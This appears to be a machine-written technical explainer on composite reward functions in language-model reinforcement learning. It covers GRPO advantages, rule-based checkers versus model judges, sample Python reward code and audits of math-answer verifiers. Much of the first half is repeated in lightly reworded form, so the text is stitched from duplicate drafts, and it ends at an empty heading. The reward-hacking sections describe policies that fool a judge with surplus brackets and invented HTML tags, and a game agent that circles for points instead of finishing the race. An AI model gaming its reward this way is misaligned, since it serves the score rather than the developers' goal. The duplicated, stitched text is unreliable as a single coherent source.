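# Composite reward functions for language models: designing the parts, writing them as code and testing them

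## What a composite reward is and how it trains a model

Developers first train a large language model to continue text, then usually train it to imitate example answers to requests. Many then add a stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes its own responses, a reward function gives each response a number (the reward), and a training algorithm changes the model so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

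A reward function can be a single test, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. Developers usually also want the answer to be where software can find it and the response to be a tolerable length. A composite reward scores each of these properties with a separate measure, called a component, and combines the scores into one training signal. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known example, in which a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on two equally weighted components, one for a correct answer and one for keeping the reasoning between designated tags. The paper reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

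### One step of training

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training loop in detail. The version relevant here has five steps.

1. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, together with any reference data that the reward function needs, such as the known answer to a problem.
2. The policy writes several responses to that one prompt. Each is a rollout, and they differ because the policy picks its words partly at random.
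3. The reward function scores every rollout.
4. The program compares the scores with one another and converts each into an advantage, which expresses how much better that rollout did than the others for the same prompt.
5. The program updates the policy. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, rollouts with a negative one less likely, and the slightly altered policy goes on to the next prompts.

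DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses. That is too many for people to read, so a reward function has to work unattended on text its designer never saw.

The update in step 5 is proportional to A · ∇ log π(y | x). Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make y more likely, and A is the advantage, which reverses that direction when it is negative. The reward function affects the policy only through A. The most common algorithm also applies the same A to every token (word fragment) of the response, so if the policy makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake along with the rest of the response.

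Most implementations limit how far one batch can move the probabilities. Some also penalize drift from a frozen copy of the starting model, though Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have switched this penalty off.

### From component scores to an advantage

The list of component scores that one response receives is its reward profile. A weighted sum is the simplest way to turn a profile into a single reward:

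R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wK·rK

The scores r1 to rK come from the K components, and the weights w1 to wK set how much each component counts. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes adding up the components and applying GRPO to the total as the general practice when there are several rewards.

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. It computes the advantage of rollout i in a group of G rollouts as

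Ai = (Ri − mean(R1, ..., RG)) / std(R1, ..., RG)

which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) needs a second large network to estimate how good a response ought to be. GRPO uses the other rollouts for that purpose and saves the memory.

With this formula, adding 5 to every reward changes no advantage, and neither does multiplying all the weights by ten, so only the ratios between weights matter when choosing them. If all the rollouts in a group score the same, their advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, whether the rollouts were all good or all bad.

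A rare success, however, gets a large advantage. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If eight of sixteen rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1, but if only one is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. Lambert treats this as a trade-off. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, and a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for that reason. But a prompt with one success in sixteen may be the hard case that the policy most needs to learn from.

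### Reward models, judges and checkers

The term "reward model" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense it is a trained network that predicts human preference. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, describes the usual recipe: collect pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, attach to a language model an output layer that produces a single number, and train it until the preferred response of each pair tends to get the higher number. The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response i to response j is

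P(i > j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ri − rj))

A response that scores two points higher than another has about an 88% chance of being preferred. The network learns what makes a response good from pairs of responses, without written criteria.

Practitioners also use "reward model" loosely, for any code that gives out reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists a "rule-based Reward Model" next to a model-based one, although the rule-based one only matches answers and runs test cases. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, gives "rule-based" and "verifiable" as other names for rewards of this kind. The second name is the source of the abbreviation RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The terms "checker" and "judge" are less confusing. A checker is hand-written code that scores a response by fixed rules, and a judge is a trained model that scores it. A judge may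 be a preference network of Lambert's kind or a general language model with a prompt that lists the criteria.

Code has several advantages over a judge. It doesn't need a second large network, and the rule-based module in DeepSeek's training system uses no GPU memory. Small checks on text finish almost instantly, but code isn't always fast. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the same module, which also has to execute programs, as time-consuming, so the system runs it in parallel with other stages to hide the delay. A checker with no random element always gives the same response the same score. A developer can also read the rule to see why a response scored 0, and edit the code if the rule is wrong.

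DeepSeek's engineers also thought rules were harder to exploit, and they avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct comparison of a rule and a model judge on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5% test accuracy and reached 72.9% when trained on a correctness rule plus a format rule. The researchers then replaced the correctness rule with a judge of the same size, which could see the true answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. Accuracy fell to 1.9% when nothing restrained the update. In runs with a smaller policy, responses filled up with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled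 the judge.

That judge was very weak by current standards, and constraining the training helped a lot. A penalty for drifting from the starting model brought the larger policy to 55.5%, and the researchers' own method, which discourages steep updates, brought it to 67.8%. Still, in every setting they tried, the policy trained with the judge did worse than the one trained with the rule.

Code cannot reliably score every kind of response. DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of its mathematics data because it was hard to determine whether they were correct, and it used trained reward models for general requests, where no rule could determine which response was better. Even in mathematics, the same answer can be written in many ways, and a judge can recognise equivalents that the author of a rule never thought of. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that compare responses with reference answers,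 also criticises rule-based functions for depending on many hand-made heuristics and often lacking robustness.

### The components as code

Training libraries use much the same interface for reward code. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the documentation for the open-source library TRL, describes a reward function that takes a batch of completions (the library's word for responses), their prompts and any other dataset columns, such as reference answers. The function must return a list with one number per completion. Swift's *Reward Function* describes nearly the same interface for another library.

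To build a composite reward in TRL, a developer passes a list of reward functions and, optionally, a list of weights, which default to 1. By default, the trainer samples eight rollouts per prompt, adds up the weighted scores and then normalises the total. It logs the mean and standard deviation of each component separately, which is useful because the total can rise while one component falls.

A reward function may also return None for prompts that do not concern it, so one run can mix mathematics with programming. The documentation's example has a bug. Its dataset labels the programming prompts "code", but the function meant to score them checks for "coding", so it returns None for every prompt and the programming answers get no score.

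The following Python example has one component each for correctness, format and length. A response should end with a line such as "Answer: 42".

```python
import re
from statistics import mean, pstdev

def final_answer(text):
    """Return what follows 'Answer:' on the last line, or None."""
    lines = text.strip().splitlines()
    found = re.fullmatch(r"Answer: *(.+)", lines[-1]) if lines else None
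    return found.group(1) if found else None

def correct(completions, reference, **kwargs):
    return [float(final_answer(c) == ref)
            for c, ref in zip(completions, reference)]

def well_formed(completions, **kwargs):
    return [float(final_answer(c) is not None) for c in completions]

def short_enough(completions, max_words=40, **kwargs):
    return [float(len(c.split()) <= max_words) for c in completions]

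COMPONENTS = [(1.0, correct), (1.0, well_formed), (1.0, short_enough)]

def composite(completions, reference):
    weighted = [[w * score for score in f(completions, reference=reference)]
                for w, f in COMPONENTS]
    return [sum(scores) for scores in zip(*weighted)]

def advantages(rewards):
    spread = pstdev(rewards)          # divides by n, not n - 1
    if spread == 0:
        return [0.0] * len(rewards)
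    return [(r - mean(rewards)) / spread for r in rewards]
```

All three components return 0 or 1, but a component can also give partial credit, which is a score in between for a partly correct response. The first two components overlap because `correct` checks for the answer only where the format puts it. A response that has the right sum but omits the last line therefore loses both points. Such overlap is common in practice. Ackermann and colleagues explain that rule-based rewards require a fixed format partly so that the code can distinguish the final answer from the same number appearing earlier in the reasoning.

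### Four rollouts

Suppose the prompt asks what 14 pens cost at 3 dollars each, and the reference answer is "42". The policy writes four rollouts. A reaches 42 after a very long calculation, B gives 45 in one line, C rambles before giving 45, and D gives 42 in two lines. All four end with a properly formatted answer line.

| Rollout | Correct | Format | Length | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
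| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.41 |

The mean of the sums is 2. The squared deviations from it are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and dividing their total by four gives a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. (Some implementations divide by three, one less than the number of rollouts, which would make the two outer advantages ±1.22 and leave the order alone.)

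C and D get the advantages they should. A is right and B is wrong, yet both have an advantage of zero, so the update neither encourages the correct answer nor discourages the wrong one. The two rollouts are already tied in the summed reward, before the standard deviation is applied, because equal weights make a correct answer worth exactly as much as staying under 40 words. A heavier weight on correctness would break the tie, as would a gate, a rule that counts the length component only when the answer is correct.

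The format component has no effect in this group. Every rollout earns the point, so it raises the mean by as much as it raises each reward, and the four advantages would be the same without it. A component affects training only when rollouts for the same prompt differ on it. Early in training, when some rollouts have the answer line and others lack it, format may have the most influence on the advantages. Once the policy has learned the format, the component mostly helps prevent relapse, because a rollout that omits the line loses a point that the rest of its group earns.

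Normalising total rewards within a group can also hide how many components a rollout satisfied. Liu and colleagues consider groups of two rollouts with two components worth 0 or 1 each. A group with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2, although the better rollout satisfies one component in the first group and both in the second.

### Errors and reward hacking

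A reward function can reject a good response (a false negative) or accept a bad one (a false positive). In the pen example, "Answer: 42 dollars" is a false negative because the code compares strings and the reference is "42". Hugging Face's sample format check would produce many more because the dots in its regular expression do not match line breaks under Python's default settings, so any response that spreads its reasoning over two lines scores 0. A rollout that reaches 42 through two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out is a false positive.

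False negatives waste good rollouts and push the policy away from producing them. I think false positives worry designers more, because training makes them more frequent.

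## What a composite reward is and how it trains a model

Developers train a large language model in stages. The model first learns to continue text, then usually learns to answer requests by imitating examples. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a reward function gives each one a number, the reward. A training algorithm then changes the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

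A reward function can be a single test, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. Developers usually also want the answer to appear where software can find it and the response to be a tolerable length. A composite reward scores such properties separately and combines the scores into one training signal. Each measure is called a component. For example, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on two equally weighted components, one for a correct answer and one for keeping the reasoning between designated tags. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

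### One step of training

Lambert describes the training loop at length in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The loop has five steps when the model generates several responses per prompt.

1. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, together with any reference data that the reward function needs, such as the known answer to a problem.
2. The policy writes several responses to that one prompt. Each is a rollout, and they differ because the policy picks its words partly at random.
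3. The reward function scores every rollout.
4. The program compares the scores with one another and converts each into an advantage, which expresses how much better that rollout did than the others for the same prompt.
5. The program updates the policy. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, rollouts with a negative one less likely, and the slightly altered policy goes on to the next prompts.

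During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored responses in total. Nobody reads that many, so a reward function has to work without a person checking each score, on text its designer never saw.

The update in step 5 is proportional to A · ∇ log π(y | x). Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, the gradient ∇ log π is the direction that moves the model's parameters to make y more likely, and A is the advantage. A negative A reverses the direction. A is a single number, and the reward function's assessment of a response affects the policy only through it. Several popular algorithms also apply the same A to every token (word fragment) of the response, so if a rollout makes a mistake, corrects it and ends on the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake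 too.

Common implementations limit how far one batch can move the probabilities. Some also penalize the model for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model, though Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have switched this penalty off.

### From component scores to an advantage

The list of component scores that one response receives is its reward profile. A weighted sum is the simplest way to turn a profile into a single reward:

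R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wK·rK

The K components produce the scores r1 to rK, and the weights w1 to wK set how much each component counts. According to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *GDPO*, the general practice when there are several rewards is to add up the components and pass the total to GRPO.

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. It computes the advantage of rollout i in a group of G rollouts as

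Ai = (Ri − mean(R1, ..., RG)) / std(R1, ..., RG)

which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) needs an additional large network to estimate how good a response ought to be. GRPO uses the other rollouts for that purpose and saves the memory.

Adding 5 to every reward or multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the advantages in this formula unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. If all the rollouts in a group score the same, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, whether the rollouts were all good or all bad.

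A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rare. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If eight of sixteen rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. Lambert treats this as a trade-off. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, and a variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for that reason. But a prompt with one success in sixteen may be the hard case that the policy most needs to learn from.

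### Reward models, judges and checkers

The term "reward model" has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense it is a trained network that predicts human preference. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, describes the usual recipe: collect pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, attach to a language model an output layer that produces a single number, and train it until the preferred response of each pair tends to get the higher number. The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response i to response j is

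P(i > j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ri − rj))

A response with a two-point lead therefore has about an 88% chance of being preferred. The network learns what makes a response good from the pairs, without anyone writing down the criteria.

Practitioners use "reward model" loosely for any code that gives out reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists a "rule-based Reward Model" next to a model-based one, although the rule-based one works by matching answers and running test cases. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that such rewards are also called "rule-based" or "verifiable". The second name gives the abbreviation RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Two clearer terms are checker, for hand-written code that scores a response by fixed rules, and judge, for a trained model that scores it. A judge may be a preference network of the kind Lambert describes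 or a general language model prompted with the criteria.

Code has several advantages over a judge. It doesn't need a second large network, and the rule-based module in DeepSeek's training system uses no GPU memory. Small checks on text finish almost at once, but checkers that execute programs can be slow. The DeepSeek module has to do this, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the engineers ran it in parallel with other stages to hide the delay. A checker with no random element gives the same response the same score every time. A developer can also read the rule to see why a response scored 0, and change the code if the rule is wrong.

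DeepSeek's engineers also thought rules were harder to exploit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls rule-based validation resistant to manipulation, and the team did not use neural reward models on reasoning tasks for DeepSeek-R1 because it had found them open to exploitation in large-scale training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule with a model judge almost directly on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Training on a correctness rule plus a format rule raised the test accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy from 37.5% to 72.9%. The researchers then replaced the correctness rule with a judge of the same size, which was given the true answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. Without any restraint on the update, accuracy fell to 1.9%. A policy a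 third the size averaged 52.1% with the rule and 20.7% with the judge over three runs each. The researchers saw responses fill up with surplus brackets and new HTML tags, which fooled the judge.

That judge was very weak by current standards, and constraining the training helped a lot. A penalty for drifting from the starting model brought the larger policy to 55.5%, and the researchers' own method, which discourages steep updates, brought it to 67.8%. But in every setting compared, the policy trained with the judge scored lower than the one trained with the rule.

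Code can score fewer kinds of response than a trained model can. DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of its mathematics data because their correctness was hard to determine, and it used trained reward models for general requests, where the aim was to capture human preferences. Even in mathematics, the same answer can be written in many ways, and a judge can recognise equivalent forms that the author of a rule did not anticipate. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that compare responses with reference answers, similarly criticises rule-based functions for depending on many hand-made heuristics and often lacking robustness.

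### The components as code

Training libraries use much the same interface for reward code. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of the documentation for the open-source library TRL, describes a reward function that receives a batch of completions (responses), their prompts and any other dataset columns, such as reference answers. The function must return a list with one number per completion. Swift's *Reward Function* describes nearly the same interface for another library.

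To build a composite reward in TRL, a developer passes a list of such functions and, optionally, a list of weights, which all default to 1. By default, the trainer samples eight rollouts per prompt, adds up the weighted scores and then normalises the total. It also logs the mean and standard deviation of each component, which is useful because the total can rise while one component falls.

A reward function can also return None for prompts it isn't meant to score, so one run can mix mathematics with programming. The documentation's example of this has an ordinary programming bug. The dataset labels the programming prompts "code", but the function meant to score them looks for "coding", so it returns None for every prompt and no function scores the programming answers.

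The following Python example has three components, for correctness, format and length. It is written for responses that end with a line such as "Answer: 42".

```python
import re
from statistics import mean, pstdev

def final_answer(text):
    """Return what follows 'Answer:' on the last line, or None."""
    lines = text.strip().splitlines()
    found = re.fullmatch(r"Answer: *(.+)", lines[-1]) if lines else None
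    return found.group(1) if found else None

def correct(completions, reference, **kwargs):
    return [float(final_answer(c) == ref)
            for c, ref in zip(completions, reference)]

def well_formed(completions, **kwargs):
    return [float(final_answer(c) is not None) for c in completions]

def short_enough(completions, max_words=40, **kwargs):
    return [float(len(c.split()) <= max_words) for c in completions]

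COMPONENTS = [(1.0, correct), (1.0, well_formed), (1.0, short_enough)]

def composite(completions, reference):
    weighted = [[w * score for score in f(completions, reference=reference)]
                for w, f in COMPONENTS]
    return [sum(scores) for scores in zip(*weighted)]

def advantages(rewards):
    spread = pstdev(rewards)          # divides by n, not n - 1
    if spread == 0:
        return [0.0] * len(rewards)
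    return [(r - mean(rewards)) / spread for r in rewards]
```

All three components return 0 or 1, but a component can also give partial credit, a score in between for a response that is partly right. The first two components overlap because `correct` looks for the answer only where the format puts it. A response that gets the sum right but omits the last line therefore loses both points. Ackermann and colleagues explain that rule-based rewards typically require a fixed format, partly so that the code can tell the final answer from the same number appearing midway through the reasoning.

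### Four rollouts

Suppose the prompt asks what 14 pens cost at 3 dollars each, and the reference is "42". The policy writes four rollouts. A is a very long calculation that ends with 42. B gives 45 in a single line. C rambles and also ends with 45, and D gives 42 in two lines. All four end with a correctly formatted answer line.

| Rollout | Correct | Format | Length | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
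| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.41 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.41 |

The mean of the sums is 2. The squared deviations from it are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and dividing their total by four gives a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. (Some implementations divide by one less than the number of rollouts, here three, which would make the two outer advantages ±1.22 and leave the order alone.)

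C and D get the advantages they should. But A is right and B is wrong, yet both have an advantage of zero, so the update neither encourages the correct answer nor discourages the wrong one. They tie because equal weights make a correct answer worth exactly as much as staying within 40 words. The tie is already present in the summed rewards, so the standard deviation doesn't cause it. Weighting correctness more heavily would break the tie, as would a gate, a rule that counts the length component only when the answer is correct.

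The format component has no effect in this group. Every rollout gets the point, which raises the mean by as much as it raises each reward, so removing the component would leave all four advantages unchanged. A component affects training only when rollouts for the same prompt score differently on it. Early in training, when some rollouts have the answer line and others lack it, format may account for most of the training signal. Once the policy has learned the format, the component mostly helps keep the policy from unlearning it, since a rollout that drops the line will again get a lower format score than the rest of its group.

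Normalisation can also hide how many components a rollout satisfies. Liu and colleagues consider groups of two rollouts scored on two components, each worth 0 or 1. A group with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2, although the better rollout satisfies one component in the first group and both in the second.

### Errors and reward hacking

A reward function can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a good response that the function rejects. In the pen example, "Answer: 42 dollars" is a false negative because the code compares strings and the reference is "42". The sample format check in Hugging Face's documentation would produce many more. The dots in its regular expression do not match line breaks under Python's default settings, so any response whose reasoning spans more than one line scores 0. A false positive is a bad response that the function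 accepts, such as a rollout that reaches 42 because two arithmetic mistakes cancel out.

False negatives push the policy away from good responses. False positives can become more common during training. If the one accepted rollout in a group of sixteen is a false positive, it gets the full +3.87, the policy becomes more likely to write similar responses, and later groups contain more of them. This leads to reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward without doing what the designer wanted.

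The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, hitting them each time they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

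DeepMind (2020) later discussed the case as a fault of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. These extra rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based, which means roughly that an agent gains no net shaping reward by returning to where it started. The extra components of a composite reward carry a similar risk. The designer adds them to support the main goal, but the policy can collect them without reaching it, as rollout B did.

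*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. It proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. If neither is constant, some change of policy will raise one and lower the other, but the result doesn't show whether training will find it.

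Anyone watching the boat could see that it was not racing, but the developer of a language model needs a held-out measure, one that tracks the real goal and never serves as reward. Ackermann and colleagues used accuracy on unseen test questions, and found a mild problem even though their rewards came from rules rather than a judge. On GSM8K, their smaller policy reached 52.1% when trained with correctness and format components. With their restraint on steep updates, it reached 56.2%, and its format score was slightly lower. They regard the unrestrained policy's attention to the easy format component as a kind of reward hacking, even though neither component is hackable on its own.

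A good result on a held-out measure is better evidence that the policy is good than that the reward function is. *Sailing by the Stars* cites experiments in which random and even incorrect rewards worked like correct ones for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math.

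## Checking a mathematical answer in code

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, credits DeepSeek-R1 with popularising verifiable rewards, on which most open reasoning models now depend. For mathematics, the difficult part is deciding when two answers are the same. The string comparison in the pen example fails on "42 dollars", and real mathematics problems are harder to check because a correct answer may be written as a fraction, a decimal, a percentage or an algebraic expression.

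### From a response to a verdict

Hugging Face's open-source library *Math-Verify* extracts an answer from the response, converts it into an object in SymPy (a Python library for symbolic algebra) and compares it with the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes using the library to re-score all 3,751 models on a public leaderboard whose earlier mathematics evaluation was broken.

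The code first extracts the final answer from the policy's response. Many prompts include an instruction to put this answer in \boxed{}, a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas. Math-Verify tries several patterns in order of priority and checks the last match first, since earlier numbers are often intermediate results. The code then normalises the text by removing differences that don't affect the meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs and a closing full stop. Careless edits can change the answer. For example, deleting every comma turns 1,000 into 1000 but also turns the pair 1,2 into 12.

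A parser then turns the text into a number or an expression. To compare two expressions symbolically, the code subtracts one from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero, so (a+5)(b+2) matches its expanded form. Rounded answers need a numeric tolerance instead. With a relative tolerance of 0.0001, 3.1416 matches π but 3.14 does not.

Simplifying some expressions can take a very long time, so the checker also needs a time limit. The default is 5 seconds for one reward class built on Math-Verify (*math rubric*) and 30 seconds for another from CAMEL-AI (*camel.verifiers.math verifier*).

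The last decision is how to handle parsing failures. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* returns an error status, rather than marking the answer wrong, if the answer or the reference can't be parsed. An unreadable answer should normally score 0, so that training discourages such answers. If the reference is unreadable, no answer can match it, so the developer should repair it or drop the problem before training.

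The following functions apply these steps to plain numbers, and `equal` could replace the string comparison in the pen example.

```python
import re
from fractions import Fraction

def normalise(text):
    text = text.strip().rstrip(".$ ").lstrip("$ ")
    text = text.replace("\\%", "%")
    text = re.sub(r"(?<=\d),(?=\d{3}\b)", "", text)   # 1,000 -> 1000
    # The first group keeps 3\frac{1}{2} from turning into 31/2.
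    return re.sub(r"(?<!\d)\\d?frac\{(\d+)\}\{(\d+)\}", r"\1/\2", text)

def parse(text, unit=None):
    """Return an exact number, or None if the text is not a number."""
    text = normalise(text)
    if unit and text.endswith(unit):
        text = text[:-len(unit)].rstrip()
    percent = text.endswith("%")
    try:
        value = Fraction(text.removesuffix("%").rstrip())
    except (ValueError, ZeroDivisionError):
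        return None
    return value / 100 if percent else value

def equal(answer, reference, unit=None):
    expected = parse(reference, unit)
    if expected is None:
        raise ValueError(f"unreadable reference: {reference!r}")
    return answer is not None and parse(answer, unit) == expected
```

Suppose the reference is "1/2" and the dataset gives the unit as "m" where the question has one.

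| Extracted answer | Unit in dataset | Parsed value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | none | 1/2 | accept |
| 0.5 | none | 1/2 | accept |
| 50% | none | 1/2 | accept |
| 0.5 m | m | 1/2 | accept |
| 0.5 m | none | unreadable | reject |
| 50 cm | m | unreadable | reject |

The last two rejections are false negatives. If the question asks for a percentage, the reference is probably "50", and the code also wrongly rejects "50%" because it reads the answer as one half. Passing "%" as the unit fixes that. A checker could instead accept the reference multiplied or divided by 100, but then it would accept "50" when the correct answer is a probability of 0.5.

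Removing units can also make different answers match. Training code from Ant Group (2025) contains a fixed list of unit words that includes "mph", "kmph" and "monkey". If a checker deletes the unit from both the model's answer and the reference answer, it treats 30 mph and 30 kmph as the same.

Even this short program needs a time limit. The answer "1e999999999" has eleven characters, but `Fraction` would try to expand it into an integer with a billion digits.

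### An audit of four checkers

Testing a checker usually requires people to label which answers are right. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026), an audit of such checkers, avoids the labelling by starting from the reference answers. A script rewrites each reference without changing its mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop or replacing \frac with \dfrac. The rewritten answer is still correct, so any rejection is a false negative. Other rewrites change the meaning, for example by adding 1, so any acceptance is a false positive. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

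Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations, two of which used the Math-Verify library with different settings.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser descended from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | whitespace and punctuation |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | unreduced fractions |
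| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 79.9% | whitespace and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | whitespace and punctuation |

These percentages don't give a reliable ranking. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the four sets of tests differ. About 2,000 of the references were synthetic, and excluding them narrows the range to 57.5%–88.3% and swaps the top two checkers. Models also don't produce every variant equally often, so the audit doesn't measure what share of correct rollouts would score 0.

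The causes of the failures are more useful to a developer than the totals. Whitespace and punctuation cause 93.0% of the failures in Math-Verify's default setting. Both settings reject \frac{1}{2} when a full stop or a line break follows it, which a developer can fix with a line of code before calling the library.

The cascade, by contrast, sometimes returns no verdict. Parsing failed on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites, and the cascade accepted all the others. Xin therefore recommends reporting how often a checker returns a verdict separately from how often the verdict is right. In training, a program that scores every exception as 0 would make a parsing failure indistinguishable from a wrong answer.

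Results also differed for answers with units or percent signs. The default Math-Verify setting accepted all 2,782 answers with a trailing unit and all 20 with a percent sign. The plain-expression setting accepted half of the answers with units and none of those with percent signs. Xin doesn't count these differences as defects, since a designer could reasonably choose either behaviour, but a developer who changes the setting changes the reward.

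The audit also found a false positive that depends on the size of the answer. The cascade accepts a number if

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

The cascade allows an error of 0.01% of the reference answer. For a reference of 500, that is 0.05, so 501 fails. For 10,000 it is 1, so 10,001 passes. For 1,000,000, an answer could be wrong by 100 and still earn full reward. In 1,287 tests with answers that were off by one, the cascade accepted none when the reference was below 10,000 and all of them when it was 10,000 or more. The overall acceptance rate of 16.0% does not show this threshold. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

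### How many correct responses the rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested checkers on answers that models had written. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, generated two responses to each problem, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label whether each response matched the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000, these labels agreed closely with those of two people.

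The study reports precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) and recall (the share of correct responses that the checker accepts). The table covers responses from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The mathematics columns give the lowest and highest figures across the four datasets. The science dataset includes fields such as physics and finance.

| Checker | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
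|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 1.00 | 0.78–0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.86–0.95 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

When these rules accept an answer, it almost always matches the reference, though the model may have guessed it. But they also reject some correct answers, such as 45° where the reference is π/4. Recall, the share of correct answers that the rules accept, was lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers are more complicated to compare.

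*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined only rejections. The researchers collected 226,000 responses that Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker, had marked wrong, and asked two language models to reassess them. Both models judged 38.5% of the responses to be correct. When the researchers reviewed 200 of these by hand, they disagreed with the models on one. The most frequent causes of the wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer or the reference, formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

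That share is compatible with the much higher recall in Huang's study, because the two figures have different denominators. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are correct, and a checker accepts 72 of them and no wrong ones. Its recall is 0.9, but 8 of the 28 responses it rejects, or 29%, are correct.

In their own training runs, Xu and colleagues found that about 20% of rollouts were false negatives. At one stage the checker marked every rollout wrong for 50% of the prompts, while the language models did so for 35%. The other 15% of prompts had rollouts that the language models judged correct, but they gave the policy no signal because the checker rejected them all.

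### Consulting a model after a rejection

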